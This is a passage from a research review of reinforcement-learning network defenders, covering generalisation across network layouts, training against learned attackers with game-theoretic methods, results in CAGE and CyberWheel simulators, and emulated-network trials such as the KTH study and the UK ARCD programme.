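These tests show transfer between network layouts within one simulator. On every network, the defender has the same types of action, alerts arrive in the same format, and the simulator uses the same rules to determine whether an attack or a repair succeeds. A new host adds a row to the graph, but a new type of alert would need a new input and a new type of action would need a new output, and neither would have trained weights.

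Even a new operating system could be a problem for King and colleagues' CAGE 2 policy. The policy has a separate input for each known operating system and version, so its inputs could not correctly describe a host running an unfamiliar one.

Removing the fixed order can also remove useful information. Some CAGE 2 decoys work only on certain operating systems or free ports, and the standard observation doesn't include these details. An ordinary policy can learn which decoys work on each host from the host's position in the fixed order, but a graph policy can't. Nyberg and Johnson therefore left decoys out. Giving each host a unique label would solve the problem, but the policy would again learn rules for those particular hosts.

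Being able to handle different network layouts doesn't prepare a defender for a different attacker either. When King and colleagues trained graph policies against only one of the two CAGE 2 attackers, the policies did about as well against the other as an earlier ordinary policy did. Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers with extra types of attack against KEEP, and these attackers defeated it.

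King and colleagues did find an advantage for a graph policy against slower attackers, which skip half their turns at random. These attackers increased the CAGE 2 competition winner's losses by up to 1,982%, while the graph policy did about as well as before or better. The winner failed because it mistook the slow Meander for B-line and used the wrong specialist policy. A single policy trained on both attackers cannot make this mistake, so the advantage may not come from the graph representation, which King and colleagues credit. They also ran this test with the fixed-order policy, which collapsed when they shuffled the hosts.

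Varying the layout addresses only a few of the differences between simulators and real networks that Hicks and colleagues describe. A graph policy also needs an accurate list of hosts and links, which the simulator supplies. On a real network, a machine missing from the inventory would not appear in the graph, so the policy could neither receive its alerts nor act on it.

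## Training defenders against attackers that learn

Most network defenders train against attackers with fixed strategies, such as B-line and Meander. Hicks and colleagues warn that the defenders will be brittle if those attackers are too simple or predictable. Some researchers now train the attackers too.

### What a score against a script leaves open

The defender's expected return is u(πᴰ, πᴬ) when the defender uses policy πᴰ and the attacker uses policy πᴬ. The return that πᴰ guarantees is the minimum of u over all possible attacker policies. B-line is one of those policies, so the guaranteed return can't exceed the return against B-line, but it can be lower by any amount.

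*Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (McDonald, 2023) gives an extreme example of a defender failing against an attacker unlike the one it trained against. In a small CybORG network with five devices and games of 12 turns, the first defender trained against an attacker that chose its actions at random, and lost only 0.02 points a game. The random attacker almost never took over a host, so the defender learned never to use Restore, which carries a one-point penalty. It then lost 56.20 points a game to the first trained attacker.

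Papers can also overstate how well a defender does against the scripted attacker it was tested on. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning entry in a CAGE competition, which averaged −8.09 against B-line over 100 steps. Since a compromised operational server loses the defender 10 points a turn, the paper concludes that the server is on average never compromised. But the average could be the same if the server were compromised for one turn in up to four out of five episodes.

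### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a defender is the attacker policy that gives it the lowest return:

BR(πᴰ) = the πᴬ that minimises u(πᴰ, πᴬ)

Exploitability is how much the attacker gains by switching from its current policy πᴬ to the best response:

u(πᴰ, πᴬ) − u(πᴰ, BR(πᴰ))

This definition depends on the attacker's current policy. McDonald instead compares the defender's worst-case return with the best worst-case return that any defender could achieve. Both definitions equate the defender's loss with the attacker's gain, which is only roughly correct in CAGE 2 because the attacker's reward leaves out the defender's penalty for using the Restore action.

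A situation from McDonald's games shows why a fixed defence can be exploited. The attacker has just gained ordinary user access to the operational server. The defender can restore the server now or wait, and the attacker can try to gain root control or repeat its exploit. Both choose at the same time, but the defender's action takes effect first.

The defender loses one point when it restores the server. If it waits and the attacker gains root control, the defender loses one point for that and another for the Restore it must use next turn. If the attacker instead repeats the exploit, it ends up with user access even if the defender has just restored the server. Suppose the defender loses half a point for this access. The table shows the defender's expected loss.

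| Defence | Attacker seeks root control | Attacker repeats exploit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restore | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always wait | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Restore with probability 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the defender restores with probability p, it loses on average 2 − p points against the first attack and 0.5 + p against the second. Both losses are 1.25 points at p = 0.75, so an attacker who knows this probability can't gain from it. No defence can guarantee a smaller average loss, because an attacker who chooses each attack half the time takes an average of 1.25 points whatever the defender does.

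These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. If the defender always restores, an attacker playing its best response gains 0.25 points more than the equilibrium attacker, and if the defender always waits, it gains 0.75 more. The defender's mixture isn't the best defence against every attacker, since waiting loses only 0.5 points against one that always repeats its exploit.

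### Alternating training and cycles

The obvious way to use learned attackers is to train one against the current defender, retrain the defender against it, and repeat, but in the server example this process never settles. Against a defender that always waits, the attacker learns to seek root control. The defender then learns to restore at once, the attacker learns to repeat its exploit, and the defender goes back to waiting. Each update improves the result against the latest opponent, but after four updates both sides are back where they started.

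McDonald saw trained policies follow this pattern in CybORG. The pattern resembles the earlier cycle in which a detector and an attacker kept adjusting to each other's upload limits.

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) extended CyberBattleSim, a simulator for training attackers, so that attackers and defenders could learn together. According to Potteiger and colleagues, the defenders learned to significantly reduce the attackers' progress. But success against attackers from the same training run does not rule out a cycle, in which defenders adapt to the current attackers and become vulnerable again to earlier ones.

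*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) also lets attackers train in CAGE 4, which normally allows only the defenders to do so. It compares evolving both sides with evolving one side while the other stays fixed.

### Training against a population

Population methods avoid simple cycles by keeping old opponents. McDonald used fictitious play, in which each new defender trains against attackers drawn at random from all earlier generations, and each new attacker trains against earlier defenders in the same way. A defender that always waits no longer performs well in training, because the pool still contains attackers that try to gain root control.

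McDonald's 100 generations of training took about 30 minutes each, or roughly 50 hours in total, for a very small network. Progress slowed partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the training games, about 10% at generation 10 and 2% at generation 50.

The best defender lost at most 5.39 points a game to any attacker in the pool. McDonald then froze it and trained four new attackers from scratch against it. The one chosen for further testing took 5.36 points a game in training and 5.38 over 1,000 more games, so McDonald found no worse weakness this way. This is good evidence that the defender was hard to exploit, although the new attackers used the same learning algorithm and settings as the old ones.

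The trade-off for this protection was a larger loss against the most robust trained attacker. The defender lost 4.79 points, while a specialist trained only against that attacker lost 4.02.

The policies also depended on the simulator's rules. For example, the defender might let the attacker gain root control on the last turn, when the loss no longer affected the score. As McDonald acknowledges, a policy can therefore be close to unexploitable in the simulator and still be a poor choice for a real network.

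### Double oracle and its approximations

Double oracle chooses opponents more carefully than fictitious play. It starts with a few policies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the equilibrium mixtures for a game restricted to the policies found so far.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, considering all possible policies.
3. Add any new best responses to the game. Stop if neither side has found an improvement.

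In the server example, suppose the defender starts with "wait" and the attacker with "repeat exploit". The attacker's best response is to seek root control, which is added to its list. In the new restricted game the attacker always seeks root control, so the defender adds "restore". All four actions are now available, the equilibrium is the 75% mixture, and the algorithm stops.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that double oracle reaches an equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019), an early use of double oracle in network defence, adds the condition that both sides have a finite number of policies. But computing even one exact best response is intractable in a large network game.

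Policy-space response oracles keep the same loop but use reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses, as *CyGym* (2025) describes. These responses are still difficult to learn when a player can act on any combination of devices at once. For a single type of action, 13 devices give 8,192 combinations. *CyGym* therefore uses a learned estimate of each action's value to guide its search.

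When responses are approximate, the loop may stop because no better attack exists or because training failed to find one. A successful learned attack proves that the defender is exploitable, but the measured exploitability is only a lower bound on the true value, so failing to find an attack doesn't rule one out.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, applied double oracle to deep reinforcement-learning defenders. Two of their contributions address the weak point, the search for best responses:

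- **Faster training.** Potential-based reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ rates how promising a state is and γ is the discount factor. The added terms largely cancel over an episode, so the agent gets earlier feedback without a change in which policy is best.
- **Several learning methods.** Their version can use more than one method to search for responses, which makes it less likely that a weakness goes unnoticed because one method failed.

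Miles, one of Palmer's co-authors, had earlier reported figures in *AI vs. AI* (2024) for a framework that also uses multiple response oracles. It produces an ensemble of defenders weighted according to the Nash equilibrium. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2, and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in another simulator, PrimAITE.

Miles takes the negative value to show that the attacker was unable to win. But true exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current policy. The −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing ones. The defenders may well have become more robust, but the final figure shows only that this search for a stronger attacker failed, and a better search might have succeeded.

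Another reason to look for weaknesses before deployment, according to Miles, is that military defenders may operate where poor connectivity or safety rules make retraining difficult.

### Learned attackers in CAGE 2

Potteiger and colleagues at Vanderbilt University trained attackers against two strong CAGE 2 defenders: the competition winner described earlier and the graph-based KEEP.

They also gave some attackers the stealthy exploit, denial of service or both. Denial of service floods a host, which can distract the defender, but the attacker can't advance on that host while the flood continues.

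The original reward gives little guidance to an attacker that has not yet reached the operational server. Potteiger and colleagues therefore wrote a staged reward that also credits progress from one subnet to the next. When denial of service was available, the attacker first had to flood at least three hosts. They also gave the attacker's policy information about which stage it had reached.

Each attacker trained for 500 rounds of 25 episodes, with 100 steps per episode. Potteiger and colleagues ran the training four times and kept the most successful attacker, which is sensible when looking for the worst case. The table shows the share of time steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server over 1,000 test episodes. B-line and Meander scored zero against both defenders.

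| New actions | Winner, original reward | Winner, staged reward | KEEP, original reward | KEEP, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Denial of service | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Stealthy exploit | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The competition-winning defender failed even against an attacker that had only the actions B-line and Meander use. By using them differently, this attacker disrupted the server on about two thirds of all steps. A test that used only the original reward would have missed most of this weakness, because the attacker in that test reached just 0.03.

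KEEP stopped the attacker that had no new actions from causing any disruption, but this attacker still did more damage than the scripted ones. KEEP's return against it was −42.1, compared with −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. The staged reward was based on the attacker's progress towards the server rather than the defender's total loss, so −42.1 is unlikely to be KEEP's worst case.

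With the stealthy exploit, KEEP's return fell to −757.5. This shows that equilibrium methods are limited too, because they protect only against the actions in the modelled game, and a new action creates a different game.

Attackers' success against the competition winner fell from 0.66 to 0.61 when denial of service became available. An extra action can't reduce an attacker's best possible success, because the attacker can choose not to use it, so the drop suggests that some of these attackers fell short of the best response. The staged reward probably contributed to the drop by requiring floods.

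### Recovery after retraining

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP separately for each set of new actions, against a mix of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. They did not retrain the competition winner, because its rule for choosing between policies did not fit their method. The table gives KEEP's average return.

| New actions | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
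|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Denial of service | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

KEEP recovered most of its performance against the learned attackers. Disruption fell to zero in every case except the stealthy exploit alone, where it was 0.08. Losses against the scripted attackers grew by two to ten points, far less than the hundreds of points recovered. Against B-line, however, the score fell from −14.9 to −24.9, so the loss grew by two-thirds.

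The disruption figures are not fully consistent with the returns. At 10 points per disruption, a rate of 0.08 over 100 steps should subtract about 80 points, but the total loss is only 55.2. The rate of 0.43 before retraining also implies a larger loss than the one reported. Potteiger and colleagues may have calculated the two measures differently, but that would not explain such a large overall improvement.

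A more serious limitation is that the "after" results use the attacker that KEEP had just trained against. The published tables include no new attacker trained against the retrained defender, so they show that KEEP can recover from a known attack but not that it would resist a new one. In the server example, a defender that learns to restore at once also recovers completely from an attacker that seeks root control, but a new attacker can then take advantage of this defender by repeating its exploit.

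The retrained KEEP still needs the test that McDonald ran on the smaller network. Researchers would freeze KEEP, train several new attackers from scratch with the same actions, and report the lowest return that any of them caused. If that return stayed near −40, the case for robustness would be much stronger, but a fall back towards −800 would mean that retraining had only replaced one weakness with another.

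### Learned attackers in CAGE 4 and CyberWheel

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, found similar weaknesses in other simulators. They trained a language model to plan attacks on four CAGE 4 defenders and one in CyberWheel, a simulator where the defender earns rewards through decoys. They also trained ordinary attackers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train many of the defenders. The table gives the defenders' average returns, where lower values mean more damage.

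| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, graph policy | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (H-MARL3) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (H-MARL4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| CAGE 4, independent learners | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel, PPO policy | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

King and colleagues' graph policy handles changes in network layout well, but its loss grew tenfold when the trained language model attacked it. Without that training, the same model reduced the policy's return only to −499.

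The PPO attackers again show how a weak search can make a defender look robust. Against H-MARL4, the PPO attacker did a third as much damage as the script, so it was not a best response. In CyberWheel, however, the PPO attacker did slightly more damage than the language model. No single training method found the most damaging attacker in every case, which supports Palmer and colleagues' decision to allow several methods.

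Masukawa and colleagues report an average degradation of 628% in CAGE 4. That figure depends heavily on how well each defender did against the scripted attacker. H-MARL4 had the lowest return of the four defenders against the trained attacker, but its degradation was only 138% because its original score was poor. The defenders also stayed fixed, so the results show how much a dedicated attacker can degrade their performance but not whether retraining would help.

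### Attackers who change what the defender sees

An attacker can also make a defender choose badly by changing its observations, either by hiding real activity or by creating misleading signals. The stealthy exploit in the Vanderbilt study hides activity. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that an attacker has just exploited a server, and then sees no alert. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the server is compromised becomes

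0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

where d is the detection rate. At the usual 95%, the result is about 0.6%. At 10%, the rate for the stealthy exploit, it is about 9%. A defender trained with the higher rate will therefore be far too confident that the server is clean.

The stealthy exploit alone lowered KEEP's score by more than 700 points, although part of that loss may come from the different strategy the new attacker learned. The attacker did not need access to the defender's sensors or software. Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss, so KEEP could learn to handle less reliable alerts once it had trained on them.

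Floods are meant to draw the defender's attention to the wrong hosts. When denial of service was the only new action, KEEP's losses could also reflect other effects of the floods, so they do not show how much damage the distraction alone caused.

Falsifying the data that a defender receives requires more access than either of these. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, studied an attacker who interferes with a defender's training, much as poisoning corrupts a detector's updates. Their countermeasure changes the data in the opposite direction to the attacker's probable change. They report that it reduced the impact of the attack and had no significant effect on training when there was no attack. But it depends on predicting the attacker's change, so an attacker who knew about the countermeasure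 might change the data differently.

Designers can also limit the inputs an attacker could falsify. Hicks and colleagues recommend giving a defender the data it reasonably needs, but warn that irrelevant inputs may give attackers more to manipulate. However, removing inputs may make false data harder to detect, because the defender has fewer independent signals to compare.

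## Tests of reinforcement-learning defenders on running networks

All the results so far for reinforcement-learning defenders come from simulators, where an exploit or a repair is a rule in a program. An emulated network is closer to a real one because its virtual machines run ordinary operating systems and services, an attack tool has to break into them, and the defender receives only what the monitoring software records.

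### What a simulator leaves out

In CAGE 2, the simulator gives the defender a ready-made string of bits for each host. On a running network, somebody has to work out how to build that observation from log entries. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran an attack tool and simulated users on an emulated network for a week and noted which monitoring rules raised alerts. They then matched these rules by hand to 11 "attack steps", such as an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. They included most of the rules that had raised alerts, whatever the cause, because they cared more about catching attacks than about avoiding false alerts.

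To measure false alerts, they ran the network without an attacker. The chance of a false alert for a given attack step averaged 1.7% per time step without simulated users and 3.3% with them. With one time step every 30 seconds, that is about four false alerts per attack step in two hours without users and eight with them. Even without users, routine software such as Windows Defender and the mail server still produced events.

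Hicks and colleagues warn that simulators often hide this problem by giving the defender "magic" observations, information that no real sensor could reliably report, such as whether a host is compromised. Training on such observations does not teach the defender that an alert may be false.

Ordinary users can also undo the defender's actions. The simulated users in the KTH network could at first switch machines on, so they restarted computers the defender had just shut down. Nyberg and colleagues removed this ability but note that real users with poor security training might do the same. Hicks and colleagues add that a defender trained without users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal work.

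Commands can fail too. Restore always works in CAGE 2, but some commands in the KTH network never took effect, for example because a queue in the monitoring system was full. The defender continued as if they had succeeded. A shutdown command is awkward to check, because a machine that has shut down can't confirm that it did.

Other commands worked but had side effects. The first version of the command to isolate a host also stopped the host from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. A command to remove user accounts broke machines when the compromised account was the administrator's, and the researchers dropped it.

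Timing on a running network also differs from that in most simulators, which divide time into equal turns. Scanning or restoring a host may take seconds or minutes, while attackers and users carry on. Alerts can arrive late, so the KTH defender sometimes received one about a machine it had already shut down.

### Earlier tests on small emulated networks

Nyberg and colleagues found only a few earlier studies that had trained and tested defenders on emulated networks, and all of those networks had fewer than ten hosts. The table is based on their descriptions of these studies.

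| Study | Network | Attacks | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iturbe and colleagues | Four hosts and a digital measurement system | Automated with Caldera, an attack tool | 13 types of action |
| Anh Tuan Le and colleagues, later Kyriakopoulos and colleagues | Five hosts | Automated with Caldera | Tracks which steps of a known attack graph have occurred |
| Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer | Four hosts | Custom scripts | Seven types of action, mostly disabling hosts or network interfaces |
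| Reaney, McLaughlin and Grant | A different small network | A different scripted attack | Almost the same method as Hughes and colleagues |

These studies showed that a defender can learn from real software, but their conditions were simple. In Iturbe and colleagues' network, the attacker was the only user, and their paper does not mention false alerts. All the defenders were also designed for a fixed set of machines. Hughes and colleagues, and Reaney and colleagues, partly avoided this limitation by adding up alerts across the network, but the total alone doesn't show which host raised them.

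Training on an emulated network is also slow. The KTH policies were trained on 2 million simulated steps. At one step every 30 seconds, running that many steps on a single copy of the emulated network would have taken nearly two years.

### The KTH network and its attacker

Nyberg and colleagues therefore trained their defenders only in a simulator and then tested them on an emulated network. The network had 37 virtual machines, most of them running Windows, and imitated an organisation that handles aircraft maintenance, spare parts and salaries. It ran in Crate, a facility that the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses for security exercises. Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites, and a simulated administrator occasionally connected to machines and ran commands.

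The attacker was Lore, a tool that chooses its actions with a mix of machine-learning models and hand-written rules. Nyberg and colleagues used two configurations. The guided attacker ignored machines that were not on the fastest route to the payroll server. The exploratory attacker chose targets more randomly and had more types of action. Each attack lasted two hours, about as long as Lore needed to reach its goals on an undefended network.

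The defender could shut a host down or block its traffic to and from other subnets. It had no command to reverse either action. Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders:

- One did nothing.
- A hand-written rule responded to any alert by shutting down or isolating the machine concerned.
- A learned policy, built with a library called Vejde, read a database of hosts, connections and alerts. It used a graph-based design, so it did not depend on the number of hosts.
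- A second Vejde policy trained with noise. In its simulator, each attack step had a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of going unnoticed.

Every host had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At each time step, the defender incurred a cost of

Σ (C + I) over compromised hosts + Σ A over hosts shut down + ½ Σ A over isolated hosts

and its return was minus the total over the two hours. For example, an office computer had C = 2, I = 5 and A = 5. It cost seven points a step if Lore controlled it, five if the defender shut it down and 2.5 if the defender isolated it. Shutting one down by mistake an hour before the end therefore cost 600 points.

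By these figures, shutting down an office computer is worthwhile only if the chance that Lore would otherwise control it is above 5/7, or about 71%, and a single alert is seldom that reliable.

### What the defenders achieved

The researchers ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. Five people with experience analysing logs also did the task, using a monitoring dashboard and a web form with the same two commands. Three faced the guided attacker and two faced the exploratory one. The table gives average returns with simulated users present.

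| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Learned | −14,270 | −13,205 |
| Learned with noisy training | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| Human operators | −2,875 | −2,956 |

According to the study's abstract, the reinforcement-learning agents were more efficient overall than the hand-written rule, but this is true only of the policy trained with noise. The ordinary learned policy had the worst return against both attackers. It limited the attacks better than any other automated defender, but it shut down or isolated far too many healthy machines. It could also act on hosts connected to the one that raised an alert, whereas the rule acted only on that host.

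The evidence for the noise-trained policy is weaker than its overall average makes it seem. With users present, it beat doing nothing against the exploratory attacker by 2,278 points on average, but its returns had a standard deviation of 4,745. Each combination of defender, attacker and user activity had only about eight episodes, so chance could explain this difference. Even if the averages are right, the exploratory attacker would have to make up more than about 56% of attacks for this policy to beat doing nothing.

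Users roughly doubled the automated defenders' losses against the guided attacker. The noise-trained policy's return fell from −3,214 without users to −5,812 with them, and the ordinary learned policy's fell from −6,307 to −13,205. Most of the added loss came from responses to false alerts. Lore also did more damage to the ordinary policy and the hand-written rule when users were present, perhaps because it had more time to act while these defenders dealt with false alerts. Users made less difference with the exploratory attacker, which caused many alerts on the office computers even without users.

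### Why doing nothing beat every automated defender

The guided attacker took over few machines, so an undefended network lost only 2,883 points, which is the most any defender could save. The table shows how much of each defender's losses against this attacker came from the attack and how much from the defence.

| Defender | Cost of compromised hosts | Cost of shutdowns and isolation |
|---|---|---|
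| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Learned | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Learned with noisy training | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 |

The automated defenders roughly halved the damage from the attack, but each lost more points through its own actions than it would have lost to the whole attack. The ordinary learned policy lost as many points through shutdowns and isolation as it would have by keeping about ten office computers off for the full two hours.

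The human operators let Lore do more damage than any active automated defender did, but they rarely disrupted a healthy machine. Their average return was still slightly lower than doing nothing would earn, although one of the three did better, with a return of −2,372. Both operators who faced the exploratory attacker did far better than any automated defender did on average.

The comparison with an undefended network also revealed a fault in the experiment. Lore was malfunctioning in some early rounds, and until they made the comparison, the researchers thought the defenders were stopping it. From then on, they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacks worked.

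### What noisy training changed

In a simulator without false alerts, every alert is a real attack, so it makes sense for a policy to respond at once. With false alerts, the defender faces the same base-rate problem as a detector. For example, if an attack step happens in 0.5% of time steps and raises an alert 99% of the time, and the false-alert rate is 1%, only about 33% of alerts are real.

The policy trained with noise was more cautious, waiting in 94% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the ordinary policy. With users present, this caution cut losses from shutdowns and isolation by 65% against the guided attacker and 55% against the exploratory one. However, damage from the exploratory attacker rose from 1,815 to 3,032 points, because the policy sometimes let Lore into the office subnet.

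The training noise was still milder than the noise on the network. At the measured false-alert rate of 3.3%, an alert in the example would be real only 13% of the time. Training with a false-alert rate closer to 3.3% might have prevented more unnecessary shutdowns, but Nyberg and colleagues did not test this. They also seem to have tested only one trained policy of each kind, so some of the difference between the two could be due to chance in training.

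### Limits of the KTH study

Five human operators are too few to estimate precisely how well people do this task. However, the two who faced the exploratory attacker scored −3,133 and −2,617, so their lead over the automated defenders is probably not due to chance.

The ranking of the defenders also depends on the costs the designers chose. An outside party supplied the ratings, and the researchers decided how to combine them. Based on the average costs with users present, damage from the guided attacker would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the noise-trained policy to beat doing nothing, but only 1.1 times as much for the human operators to do so. An organisation with very sensitive data might reasonably weight damage this heavily, while a hospital might give even more weight to availability.

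Lore's first machine had no monitoring software, so the defender could neither see what happened there nor act on it. CAGE 2 has a similar permanent foothold, but in this test it was a mistake that nobody noticed until after the evaluation. In the training simulator, a defender could block the attacker completely. Because of another fault, the logs never recorded attempts to reach other subnets. The results therefore reflect some unintended differences between the simulator and the network, and repeating the test without these faults might favour the learned policies more.

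The study provides little evidence of how well the defenders cope with a new network layout. Between episodes, the researchers randomly removed hosts chosen from a list of three, none of which was on the guided attacker's route. The removals had no significant effect on any defender's return. Adding machines or changing the route to the payroll server would have been a harder test.

Finally, both attackers were fixed configurations of one tool. The tests did not include an attacker trained against the finished defenders, like the one Potteiger and colleagues trained in CAGE 2. An attacker who knew about the noise-trained policy might try to keep activity below the level that triggers a response, or set off false alerts so that the policy shuts down healthy machines. Either tactic could make the policy perform considerably worse.

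### Government trial programmes

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), which the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded until March 2025, tried a few defenders on physical equipment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024) describe a defender called VIRA that responded to a real attack on what they call a "real" network. This was a physical testbed with sensors, a robot, servers and laptops, not a network that an organisation relied on.

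The attacker installed a control channel, scanned the network and tried to guess passwords, and VIRA responded each time by blocking specific connections. Miles and colleagues judged all three responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's. They do not say how many trials they ran or how often VIRA blocked legitimate traffic.

Most of the programme's work up to then had used simulators, and the largest network protected by a trained defender had about 20 nodes. In a simulation of a ship's control system, defenders could still learn successful policies when each action had only a 50% chance of working. They also won over 95% of the time when they saw only 75% of alerts. These results suggest that training can prepare a defender for failed commands and missing alerts. However, false alerts were the main problem in the KTH study, and Miles and colleagues write that their projects still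 need to account for them.

Later trials used more realistic systems. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the work on defenders, reports that one team deployed defenders on Dstl's replica of a Royal Navy ship's control system. The team needed an extra layer of software between the defenders and the equipment to reduce the mismatch with the simulator. Another team installed VIRA on a drone system, and the first field trials showed that the two worked together. A third project planned to have human attackers test its defender, which would check it against adaptive attackers better than a script would. The newsletter gives no performance figures for any of these trials. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the demonstration on a military control system a world first, also without figures.

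QinetiQ, a defence company that did not train the defenders it tested, probably carried out the most systematic evaluation in ARCD. According to its *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (April 2025), evaluators first compared defenders in a simulator called PrimAITE, then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, a more realistic virtual network. They measured whether the network's users could still carry out their missions. They also checked whether the defender did harm when there was no attack, which matters because the KTH defenders did so much damage by responding to false alerts.

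QinetiQ found differences between the simulator and the more realistic network and concluded that more varied training could make defenders more robust. It published no scores, so it's impossible to tell how much performance the defender lost in the move. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Short, which reports some success with this transfer but describes it as a significant engineering challenge.

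The US defence research agency DARPA ran a related programme, CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments), from 2022 to 2025. Frazer-Nash says that BAE Systems worked with CASTLE teams to test defenders against unfamiliar attackers and network layouts. Neither Frazer-Nash nor Miles and colleagues give results from CASTLE.

The KTH study, the earlier emulation studies and the published ARCD accounts report no results from a production network, meaning one that an organisation uses for its daily work. A cautious first trial on such a network could let the defender recommend actions without carrying them out, a mode that VIRA already offers. Analysts could then count how often it would have shut down a healthy machine. The trial would not show how the attacker, the users or the network would have reacted to the shutdowns.
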